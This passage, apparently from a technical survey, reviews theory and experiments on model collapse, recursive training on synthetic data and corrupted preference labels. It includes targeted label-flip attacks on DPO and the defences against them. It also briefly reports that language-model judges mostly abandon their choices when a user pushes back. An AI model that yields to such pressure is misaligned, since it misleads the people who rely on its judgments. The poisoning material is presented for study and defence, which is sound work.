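Subtracting the models' contribution, as in the previous section, is simplest when the source of the synthetic text stays the same, but on the web it keeps changing. Each model learns from text that earlier models helped to write and then adds its own, so one model's chance errors become training data for the next. The loss of accuracy or diversity that can follow is usually called model collapse. How bad it gets depends on what happens to the human data and on whether the models' errors average out.

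### An average that learns from itself

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, start with the simplest task, estimating an average over many rounds. In round 1 all the data come from people. In every later round a share h comes from people and the rest from the latest model, and the learner can't tell which is which. Let μ be the true human average and Y_(t−1) the learner's estimate after round t−1. The new data in round t then have the average

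X_t = h × μ + (1−h) × Y_(t−1) + noise

and the new estimate Y_t is the plain average of X_1 to X_t.

Suppose people think a landlord should give 30 days' notice on average, but the first estimate is 33 by chance. With a human share of h = 0.2, the second round's data centre on 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 33 = 32.4 days, and the estimate, which averages both rounds, moves only to 32.7. After 100 rounds, about 1.3 days of the original 3-day error remain. With purely human data, 0.03 days would remain.

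The estimate has no bias, because errors above and below the truth cancel on average. The damage is to its variance. If V_t is the variance after round t, and the noise in one round's data has a variance of 1, then

V_t = (1 − h/t)² × V_(t−1) + 1/t²

The first term carries over the old errors and the second adds new noise. Old errors fade as t^(−2h). When h is above one half they fade quickly enough that the variance falls as 1/t, the same rate as with purely human data. When h is below one half the old errors dominate, and the variance falls only as t^(−2h). (At exactly one half it falls as log(t)/t.) At h = 0.1 the rate is t^(−0.2), so each tenfold cut in variance takes 100,000 times as many rounds. The recursion gives these values:

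| Human share in each later round (h) | Variance after 10 rounds | Variance after 100 rounds | Rounds until the variance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.016 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.38 | about 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.78 | about 3.1 million |
| 0 | 1.55 | 1.63 | never |

Each round represents a new generation of models, so the column for ten rounds matters most in practice. At h = 0.1, ten rounds of plain averaging give a worse estimate than the first round alone, even though every round adds some new human data. The average does not become more accurate than the first round's estimate until round 24.

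Amin and colleagues prove that other weights do better when h is small. One of their schemes gives the first round full weight and each later round a weight of h. At h = 0.1, it lowers the variance after ten rounds from 1.12 to 0.92, although in the long run the variance still falls only as t^(−0.2).

A learner who knows h and has kept the earlier estimates can extend the subtraction from the previous section by computing (X_t − (1−h) × Y_(t−1))/h, a new estimate of μ that contains none of the old errors. Its variance is 1/h², which is 100 at h = 0.1, but these estimates are independent from round to round, and the best combination has a variance of 1/(1 + (t−1)h²). At h = 0.1, this variance reaches 0.1 after 901 rounds instead of 3.1 million. Amin and colleagues show that no weighting can improve on the 1/t rate for distributions such as the Gaussian, where the plain average is the best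 unbiased estimate when all the data is human.

### Errors that a majority of labels makes permanent

When a classifier gives each item a single label, a majority of synthetic labels can preserve an error forever. Amin and colleagues assume that one true rule labels every item yes or no. Each round adds n new items. Each item gets its true label with probability h, and otherwise the previous model labels it. The learner then chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on all the data so far, a standard approach called empirical risk minimization.

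Suppose that a rare kind of item, such as an unusual type of dispute, makes up a fraction 1/n of all items. For large n, there is a 37 percent chance that the first round contains no example of it, so the first model has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, each new example of the rare item carries the wrong label with probability 1−h and the right one with probability h. The learner keeps the wrong label as long as wrong labels outnumber right ones.

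The lead of the wrong labels is a random walk that goes up one step with probability 1−h and down one step with probability h. If h is one half or more, the walk is certain to return to zero, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. If h is below one half, the walk drifts upwards and may never return. It stays above zero forever if it first steps up, with probability 1−h, and then never falls back, with probability 1 − h/(1−h), so the probability of both is 1−2h. At h = 0.2, a wrong first guess has at least a 60 percent chance of becoming permanent, however much data the learner collects afterwards.

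The effect on overall accuracy is small. The proof guarantees an average error of at least (1−2h)/(8n), or 0.0075 percent for h = 0.2 and n = 1,000. The theorem is about cases missing by chance from the first human dataset, which would barely affect a measure of average performance.

### Two ways out, and what they assume

Amin and colleagues give two algorithms whose error goes to zero for any h above zero. One occasionally releases a model that labels everything at random. In the next round, a machine label is right half the time, so any label is right with probability h + (1−h)/2, or 0.55 at h = 0.1. Correct labels therefore outnumber incorrect ones for every kind of item, including rare ones. The learner trains only on labels from these rounds, and a 1988 theorem about randomly flipped labels guarantees that it approaches the true rule.

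Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guaranteed error after t rounds falls as t^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The method is also wasteful because the developer must sometimes release a random model, which is useless as a product. With 1,000 items per round, this would happen only about twice in the first 1,000 rounds.

The other algorithm uses the fact that a label that contradicts the previous model can't have come from that model. Such a label must be true, so it marks a point where the model is wrong. The model may be right or wrong on the remaining items. Positive-unlabelled learning applies to this setting and can find the whole region where the model is wrong, and the learner then reverses the model's predictions there. The algorithm keeps each model fixed until enough contradictions have come in, and aims to halve the error with each update.

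This error falls roughly as 1/√t, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grow as 1/h, compared with 1/h⁴ for the method with random models. Progress slows as the model improves because fewer labels correct it. If a model is wrong on 2 percent of items and h is 0.1, only one label in 500 corrects it.

Both algorithms need a record of the earlier models, which would be hard to keep if the web were full of text from competing companies' models. The algorithm based on contradictions also needs h. Amin and colleagues assume h is known exactly, but they note that a developer could estimate it by releasing a model that always says yes and then one that always says no.

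The assumption of one true rule is the hardest to meet for values. Disagreement among people counts as error, as in Meister and Valiant's theorem, and the algorithm based on contradictions would treat a single dissenter's label as proof that the model is wrong. Amin and colleagues leave open the case where no rule fits all the true labels. Their classifiers therefore suit judgments that nearly everyone agrees on, which also held up best under Horowitz and Manski's bounds. The results on averages do not have this restriction, because the share of people who approve of something is an average of zeros and ones.

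### Replacing human data or adding to it

Most earlier theory of model collapse covers the extreme case in which people supply only the first round of training data. The outcome then depends on whether the developer keeps that data for later rounds.

When each model trains only on the output of the one before, errors accumulate. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) found that in regression each generation adds the same amount to the error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the result to a wide class of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. In these models, the variance after G generations is G times the variance after the first.

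For opinions, this means that minority views disappear by chance. Suppose that 10 percent of people hold a view and that each model learns its frequency from 100 answers by the previous model. The frequency goes up or down a little each time, and once it reaches zero it stays there, because the view is absent from all later training data. No step favours the majority, but the view has a 90 percent chance of dying out and a 10 percent chance of becoming the only one left. On average, one or the other happens after about 65 generations. The same mathematics describes how gene variants vanish from small populations.

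Keeping the old data changes the result. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs when each model trains on the original human data together with all the synthetic data so far. Dey and Donoho explain why across the same class of models. The data that generation g adds are only a fraction 1/g of the total, so they add only 1/g² to the variance. The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...

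never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This is the case h = 0 in the table above. In the example of the minority view, 100 human answers give its frequency to within a standard error of 3 percentage points. With accumulation the standard error stays below 4 points, even when the human answers have become a vanishing share of the data.

These statements concern variances, which are averages over many possible histories. Ott (2025) proves in a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, that for regression and for fitting a bell curve, individual histories behave the same way with probability one.

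A developer who discards old data can also avoid collapse by making each new dataset larger, if the size grows fast enough. Round t, with n_t examples, adds about 1/n_t to the variance, so the total stays finite if n_t grows as t² but not if it grows as t. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) derives a general condition on how fast the datasets must grow and finds that harder estimation problems and less efficient estimators require faster growth.

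*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable and is close to how developers pretrain language models. Each round adds n examples from the latest model to all the data collected before. If the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, the error after any number of rounds T stays of order 1/√n, as with the human data alone. The number of examples per round has to grow only with a power of log T. In this setting the human share h can go to zero without ruining the estimate, but further rounds don't improve it because they add no human data.

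Without smoothness, accumulation can fail at the first retraining. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions in which the first model is excellent but gives a tiny probability, of order 1/n, to a region that contains no human data. With a fixed positive probability, one of its n outputs lands in that region. The next model can then raise the likelihood of the data by placing a narrow spike on that point, but only by giving the whole region far too much weight. They call their examples artificial and expect neural networks to satisfy the smoothness conditions at least approximately.

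*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents the many models on the web that learn from one another as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that trains on it. A stable source is one that never changes, such as human data or a model that nobody retrains. A model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, directly or through other models. One stable source is not enough if another source fails this condition. In the paper's example, one model trains only on its own output, a second learns from both that model and a stable source, and both models collapse.

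### Bias that more data does not remove

All the results on replacement and accumulation assume that each model is trained to reproduce its data and that its errors are random. Language models also differ from people systematically, for example because their developers train them to be cautious, and the resulting bias behaves differently from random error.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, mix human data with data from a source that follows a different rule. For linear regression with d features and n examples in total, the error on human data is approximately

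σ² × d/n + (1−h)² × c²

where σ² is the noise in the labels and c² is the average squared difference between the two rules. The first term is variance and shrinks as n grows. The second is bias and doesn't depend on n at all. As in the introduction's example of A and B, the fit settles on a weighted average of the two sources.

Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse "strong" because any fixed synthetic share prevents the error from falling to zero, even if the remaining error is small. At a synthetic share of 1 percent, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of c², which would matter only if every other source of error were smaller still. At a synthetic share of 80 percent (h = 0.2), it is 64 percent of c². Giving the synthetic examples less weight reduces the remaining error, but eliminating it requires their weight to go to zero.

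The order of training can remove the lasting bias that synthetic data introduces. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most model training. Mixing human and synthetic examples in random order adds two kinds of error. Successive examples pull the model in different directions, causing a fluctuation that dies out with more data. The model also drifts steadily towards the synthetic rule, and this error remains. If the model instead trains on all the synthetic data first and then only on human data, the drift fades too, because the later stage gradually overwrites the earlier one.

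This schedule resembles what developers already do when they pretrain on the web and then fine-tune on human judgments. It requires them to know which data are human. The overwriting can also be slow, as the reward models in the introduction still carried values from pretraining after 100,000 human comparisons.

Dohmatob and colleagues' formula describes a single mixture. When a bias re-enters in every round, it grows. Suppose that 60 percent of people endorse an act and that each model's later training makes it endorse the act 2 percentage points less often than its data did. Under the recursion at the start of this section, the estimate no longer settles on the human average. The gap approaches

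2 × (1−h)/h

percentage points. At h = 0.2 this is 8 points, so the estimate drifts towards 52 percent, whereas a single mixture would be off by only 1.6 points. At h = 0.1 the gap is 18 points, and the estimate ends at 42 percent, on the wrong side of one half. The drift is slow if old data accumulate. At h = 0.2 it amounts to about 2.6 points after ten rounds and 4.6 after 100. Subtraction still works if the learner subtracts what the previous model actually wrote, including its slant, rather than what the model learned from its data.

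### When people learn from the models

The analysis so far assumes that μ, the human average, is fixed. If readers take on values from machine text, then μ, which the learner is meant to estimate, changes too.

In the previous example, suppose that people move a quarter of the way from their original view towards what the models write. Only three quarters of the human contribution then reflects the original view, so h = 0.2 acts like 0.15. The estimate drifts to 48.7 percent instead of 52, and people's own endorsement falls from 60 to 56.7 percent.

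*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a loop can entrench beliefs permanently. It defines lock-in as a set of ideas or values becoming dominant and staying so while the alternatives fade. In its model, N−1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy observations. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁ relative to its own. It then tells people the result, and they give it a weight λ₂. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although their own earlier views went into it, so they count the same evidence twice.

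Each trip around the loop multiplies the confidence in old evidence by (N−1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the effect of double counting fades and the group's beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence in the old evidence grows exponentially. New observations arrive only at a constant rate, so they can't offset this growth, and the group becomes certain of a value that is almost surely wrong. With 100 people, this happens even when λ₁ and λ₂ are just above 0.1.

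The conclusion depends on how the AI combines beliefs. In the model, the AI adds up people's confidence, so a larger group makes lock-in easier. If the AI averaged their confidence instead, with λ₁ = 1/(N−1), the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own judgment. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows. The model also assumes there is a true answer that beliefs can miss, but a question of values may not have one. For values, the more relevant prediction is a loss of diversity.

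They first looked for this loss in a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized the whole group's opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one case, the average moved from close to the middle to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the same language model played every part, the convergence may reflect the model's own tendencies as much as the feedback loop.

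Their evidence from real people comes from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations mentioned in the introduction. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how widely they were spread. Over a year, this diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

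Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. A switch can coincide with other changes, so they recommend randomized experiments. They also point to opposing forces, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human beliefs. The study measured what people brought up with a chatbot, but someone can ask about fewer moral topics without changing their mind about any of them.

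Even weak influence of this kind affects how to use a trusted sample. In the example above, a new survey would correctly report that 56.7 percent of people endorse the act, but it could not recover the original 60 percent because people's views have changed. Only data collected before the models influenced people could show the difference.

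## Experiments with corrupted preference labels

The theorems describe ideal learners, whereas developers train neural networks on finite data. Several studies have reversed or replaced a known fraction of the labels in a preference dataset and measured what a network trained on it still learns.

Most experiments with corrupted preference labels report the flip rate r, the fraction of choices that are reversed, rather than the human share h. Flip rates from 0 to 0.5 cover every possible h if machine raters choose at random, but only values of h from 0.5 to 1 if machine raters always contradict people.

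### How a reward model loses its signal

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose between two chatbot answers. Wu swapped the labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of its 160,800 training pairs, then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) as Bradley-Terry reward models on the resulting data. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

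The smaller model's accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranked correctly, fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20 percent and 4.5 points at 30 percent. It reached chance only at 50 percent. The average margin between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer shrank at much lower rates. According to a fitted curve, it halved at 16.3 percent for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma.

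The flip formula from the first theory section roughly predicts the DeBERTa result. If a model fits the corrupted data perfectly, its margin is the logarithm of the odds in that data. This margin falls to half its uncorrupted value at a flip rate of 19 percent for a nine-to-one preference and 25 percent for a nearly even one. No perfect fit could keep half its margin beyond 25 percent, so Gemma's scores must deviate from the formula, perhaps because one pass through the data was too little training. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models of different designs are weak evidence for a trend.

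Accuracy holds up longer than the margin because a smaller margin still has the right sign. Accuracy falls once the margin is small compared with sampling error. For nearly even preferences, flipping a fraction r of the labels multiplies the information in a dataset by (1−2r)². Wu's 160,800 comparisons then carry as much information as about 25,700 clean ones at r = 0.3, 6,400 at r = 0.4, and 1,600 at r = 0.45. Wu tested no rates between 30 and 50 percent, where most of the decline should occur.

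*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measures how corrupted preference labels affect the language models trained on them. Below a flip rate of 0.3, raising the rate by 0.1 lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 0.4, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the models at a flip rate of 0.45 but made them worse at 0.5. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found reward models fairly robust on four datasets with 30 percent of labels flipped, although their predicted probabilities moved towards one half.

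Wu also tested whether a corrupted reward model still picks good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the clean reward model scored the answer that the corrupted one rated highest. Choosing with the clean model raised this score by 0.335 over a random pick. With 50 percent corruption the gain was zero, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement. Its rankings correlated somewhat with answer length (rank correlation 0.39).

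### Whether people notice a swap

Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. Wu tested for it by asking 50 online workers to make 20 comparisons each. After four of the 20, the next page showed the rejected answer, described it as the worker's choice and asked for reasons. The workers missed 91 percent of these swaps. In 21 percent of cases, they justified the choice with details found only in the answer they had rejected.

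This suggests that many people hold these preferences too weakly to defend them, or even to recognize them a moment later. It doesn't mean that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong, since annotation platforms don't normally swap answers. The same workers agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1 percent of the time. The dataset's creators had found 63 percent agreement between researchers and annotators, from which Wu infers that 10 to 15 percent of the original labels are noise. That estimate may be too low, because if researchers and annotators made independent errors at the same rate, 63 percent agreement would imply an error rate of about 24 percent. The experiments flip labels in data that already contains this noise.

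Machine judges had a different weakness. Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected, and nine almost always objected. But when a user said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model agreed 91.4 percent of the time, excluding two models affected by a coding error. Machine labels can therefore depend heavily on the wording of the request.

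### Replacing labels instead of reversing them

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, seem to find much greater robustness. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset where people rated how much better one answer was than another on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. They replaced 25 to 100 percent of the ratings with levels drawn at random. With 75 percent replaced, the model still scored 72.2 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 84.3 percent for clean data.

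Much of this apparent robustness comes from defining corruption as random replacement. With two options, a random label is right half the time, so replacing a share c of the labels flips only c/2 of them. Replacing 75 percent therefore flips 37.5 percent and leaves 62.5 percent correct. On the seven-point scale, three levels favour each answer and one is a tie. After 75 percent replacement, about 57 percent of the labels for pairs with a clear preference still favour the right answer, 32 percent favour the wrong one and 11 percent are ties.

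| Ratings replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate for two options | RewardBench average | Safety questions | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 84.3 | 89.7 | 72.8 |
| 25 percent | 0.125 | 80.4 | 88.5 | 67.8 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 75.7 | 87.8 | 63.6 |
| 75 percent | 0.375 | 72.2 | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| 100 percent | 0.5 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 44.1 |

In the last row, no human ratings remain and the model performs close to chance, as Wu's model does at a flip rate of 50 percent. The results of the two studies therefore match once they are on the same scale.

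The 75 percent row is a real case of learning from a human minority (h = 0.25), but an easy one, because random ratings only dilute the human ones. Up to 50 percent replacement, safety scores fell much less than scores on hard chat questions, which fits the theoretical result that corruption affects clear-cut judgments least. Individual figures are less dependable. For example, the reasoning score rose from 61.9 to 72.4 when replacement increased from 50 to 75 percent.

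Afsharrad and colleagues also moved ratings up or down by one level. Even when they moved every rating, the average was 84.6 percent, as good as with clean data. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse a preference. The fraction of altered labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one knows how they were altered.

### Errors on close calls

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) altered 33.6 percent of 300,000 preference labels and found that reward models still learned steadily. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled the data in place of people. The answer it scored higher always won in the clean data, while the winner in the noisy data was drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Smaller reward models trained on these labels then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers,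 and the large model scored their choices.

With clean labels, the gain in score from M comparisons was nearly linear in √log M. The same pattern held with noisy labels, though less tightly. For the smallest model, a linear fit explained 99.2 percent of the variation with clean labels and 95.1 percent with noisy labels.

This growth is very slow, which helps explain why moderate corruption does so little harm. If random flips have mainly the same effect as shrinking the dataset, a flip rate of 0.3 makes 300,000 comparisons equivalent to 48,000, and √log M falls only from 3.55 to 3.28. At a flip rate of 0.45, it falls to 2.83.

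The noise in this study was also unusually harmless. A label changed only when the random draw picked the lower-scoring answer. This happened most often when the two scores were close, but the better answer was always more likely to be picked. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for exactly this kind of noise, so it adds no bias.

Errors on close calls can do far more harm. In another of Wu's experiments, swapping the 30 percent of pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, but swapping the 30 percent with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. After the small-margin swaps, DeBERTa's preferences differed from those of its clean version on 40 percent of test pairs, almost as many as after random swaps of half the labels. Aouad and colleagues' noise also fell mostly on close calls, at a similar overall rate, but Wu reversed every close call in the selected group.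 This made the wrong labels consistent with one another, which is when corruption does the most damage.

### A loss function that undoes random flips

Much of the work on resisting corruption concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's score is based on how much more probable the model now makes it than it did before this training. If z is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, the loss for the comparison is

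ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

Reversing the label changes the loss to ℓ(−z). *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) asks whether some combination of the two equals the clean loss on average when each label is flipped with a known probability r. Call the combination aℓ(z) + bℓ(−z), with z computed from the recorded label. If z now stands for the score difference under the true label, the combination averages

(1−r)[aℓ(z) + bℓ(−z)] + r[aℓ(−z) + bℓ(z)]

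For this to equal ℓ(z), the terms in ℓ(z) must add up to 1 and those in ℓ(−z) to 0:

(1−r)a + rb = 1

ra + (1−r)b = 0

The solution is a = (1−r)/(1−2r) and b = −r/(1−2r), which gives the robust loss

ℓ_robust(z) = [(1−r)ℓ(z) − rℓ(−z)] / (1−2r)

The weights a and b are 1.33 and −0.33 at r = 0.2, 3 and −2 at r = 0.4, and 25.5 and −24.5 at r = 0.49. The average is still correct, but it is now a small difference between large numbers, so random variation obscures it. At r = 0.5 the two equations have no solution, because they require (a+b)/2 to equal both 1 and 0.

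Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the robust loss can also be written as

ℓ_robust(z) = ℓ(z) − [r/(1−2r)] × z

This is the ordinary loss plus a constant pull towards the recorded winner. With random flips, the pull from correct labels outweighs the pull from wrong ones on similar pairs, which restores the lost margin. But the pull doesn't weaken as the model grows more confident, so a model flexible enough to memorize individual comparisons can lower this loss without limit by raising z on all of them, including the flipped ones.

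*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent. At those rates, the added pull is at most 0.33. With random machine raters and h = 0.2, the flip rate is 0.4 and the added pull is 2, twice the largest pull in ordinary DPO.

### Random and targeted flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compared several methods on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. They flipped 30 percent of the labels in three ways. For random flips, they chose pairs by chance. For high-impact flips, they chose the pairs whose two answers differed most in the features the model used. For targeted flips, they chose pairs that together pushed the model towards a policy on the opposite side of its starting point from the one clean data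 would produce.

The table gives the average distance between each resulting policy and the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean data. A distance of zero means the policies are identical.

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO, given r = 0.3 for the flipped data | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
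| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO was the best method under random flips and the worst under targeted ones. It pulls the model more strongly toward the given labels, which amplifies any pattern the wrong labels share. Dr. DPO gives less weight to comparisons that the model finds hard to fit. This backfires when the model has started to fit the flipped labels, because the correctly labeled comparisons then become the hard ones and get less weight.

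Trimming, Yang and colleagues' own method, removes the pairs on which a flip would have the greatest impact, without trying to identify the wrong labels. It removed every high-impact flip but only 42 percent of the targeted ones. It also needs an upper limit on the number of flips. When Yang and colleagues set that limit at 48,000 for a dataset with no flips, discarding good data moved the policy by 0.018.

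The methods in the last two rows degrade slowly because they keep the model near its starting point, but this introduces an error even on clean data. They also benefited from a starting model that had learned from the same pairs with their original labels, an advantage that a mostly synthetic corpus would not offer. Staying close to a model trained on contaminated text would preserve that model's biases.

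All these results come from a simple model with 384 fixed features. They show how the methods can fail, but the exact ranking of the methods may not carry over to full language models.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

Newer methods try to estimate the chance that a label was flipped separately for each comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* tested its version on labels whose flips depended on features of the pair, such as the length of the answers. The experiment used the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-generated preferences.

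| Flip rate | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Flip-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 0.1 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 0.2 | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 | 55.4 | 56.9 | 71.0 |
| 0.4 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

The figures are percentages of clean test pairs ranked correctly. Ordinary DPO declined steadily towards chance. Robust DPO did better than ordinary DPO up to a flip rate of 0.3, then lost nine points in one step and ended below chance. The flip-aware method hardly declined. It had an advantage, however, because the simulated flips followed a logistic formula based partly on length, and the method also used a logistic formula based on length to estimate them. To correct machine raters in this way, a developer would need to know which features make the raters' choices differ from people's.

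Robust DPO did better in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. In the paper's simulations, its relative error was about 0.03 higher than the paper's own method under both random and feature-dependent flips, while ordinary DPO's was 0.25 higher under random flips and 0.14 higher under feature-dependent ones. But every method's settings were tuned on clean validation data, which amounts to having a trusted sample. The paper's method could also correct flipped labels. At one setting it reversed between 27 and 85 percent of the flips, and it reversed more of them when they were more clear-cut.

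*PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the model's own judgment during training to find suspect labels. With 20 percent of labels flipped, it gave a flipped comparison a higher flip probability than an untouched one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It applies little correction early on, so that the model can learn general patterns before it starts to correct labels. This is sensible when most labels are right. If machines supplied most of the labels and shared a bias, the model would learn that bias first, and the minority of labels from humans would then look like errors.

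### A majority with preferences of its own

None of these experiments combines a human minority with a majority of machine raters with consistent preferences of their own. Most flip no more than half of the labels, and the raters in the 75 percent condition of Afsharrad and colleagues' study chose at random. Targeted flips come closest because the wrong labels reinforce one another, but 70 percent of the labels in that case were still correct.

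The average flip rate can badly understate the effect of such a majority. Suppose that h is 0.2 and that machines agree with people on three quarters of the pairs and disagree on the rest. For simplicity, assume there is no disagreement within either group. The overall flip rate is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, at which Wu's reward model lost only 2.5 points of accuracy. But the flip rate here is zero on the agreed pairs and 0.8 on the disputed ones, so a model that learns the majority label for each pair gets human preferences wrong on a quarter of the pairs. Robust DPO with r = 0.2 would push it further towards the machines' preferences on those pairs.

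An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. If the test labels came from the same mixture, the model would match all the labels on agreed pairs and 80 percent of those on disputed pairs. Its measured accuracy would be 95 percent, although it would agree with people on 75 percent of pairs. The experiments could measure the damage only because the researchers had kept clean test labels or a clean reference model.

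Outside preference learning, one experiment does use systematic machine errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models on 2,048 problems with checkable answers and replaced some of the correct answers with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often in 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were corrupted, but Llama models learned to reproduce the wrong answers and did poorly on new problems. Qwen's success may not extend to values, because the most frequent wrong answers to separate problems need not follow a shared rule, whereas a machine's bias about values may follow the same rule across thousands of comparisons.

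## Experiments with training text that is mostly synthetic

A synthetic document can keep much of what a person wrote, whereas a flipped preference label loses the person's choice. A model that rewrites a blog post about a family quarrel may preserve the author's view of who was at fault. If the model writes the post from a keyword instead, the view comes from the model. Both kinds of text count as synthetic, but they affect the models trained on them differently.

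### How much synthetic text a model can use

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of human and synthetic text. The human text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in a clear, encyclopedic style, turning them into questions and answers, or writing new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. In the main experiments, the synthetic share was 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so h was 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0. The researchers measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting text it has not seen.

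Rephrased text alone was no better than web pages alone. But when it made up a third of the data, models reached a given loss five to ten times faster at large data budgets. Raising the share to two thirds changed little. Models trained only on textbooks written from scratch did clearly worse than models trained on web pages, and so did models trained on two thirds textbooks. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web pages after about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read).

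Writing synthetic text also uses computing power that could go into training. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include both uses in a fixed total of computing power and look for the synthetic share that gives the lowest loss. Their human text came from educational web pages from before 2023, a cutoff that limits the amount of undetected machine-written text. A small model produced the synthetic text by rewriting these pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. The researchers predicted from small training runs that a synthetic share of 32 percent would be best for general web text when much more computing power was available. They then trained four models with 22 billion parameters on synthetic shares of 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent, and the 32 percent model had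 the lowest loss, as predicted.

The best share of synthetic text rises when human text is scarce. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues limited human text to 5 billion tokens. The rewriting model was the same size as the model being trained and had learned almost entirely from those same tokens. Without rewrites, models began to get worse after about three passes through the human text. With a budget large enough for 24 passes, 71 percent synthetic text worked best for a 3-billion-parameter model, of the shares they tried.

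The first two rows below come from Kang and colleagues and the rest from Roberts and colleagues.

| Synthetic text | Test | Best synthetic share | Human share (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages | General text | About 30 percent | 0.7 |
| Textbooks from scratch, small models | General text | Often under 5 percent | Above 0.95 |
| Rewritten educational pages | General web text | 32 percent | 0.68 |
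| Rewritten educational pages | Question answering (projected limit) | 77 percent | 0.23 |
| Rewritten educational pages | Mathematics and code | 100 percent | 0 |
| Rewritten educational pages, human text scarce | General web text | 71 percent | 0.29 |

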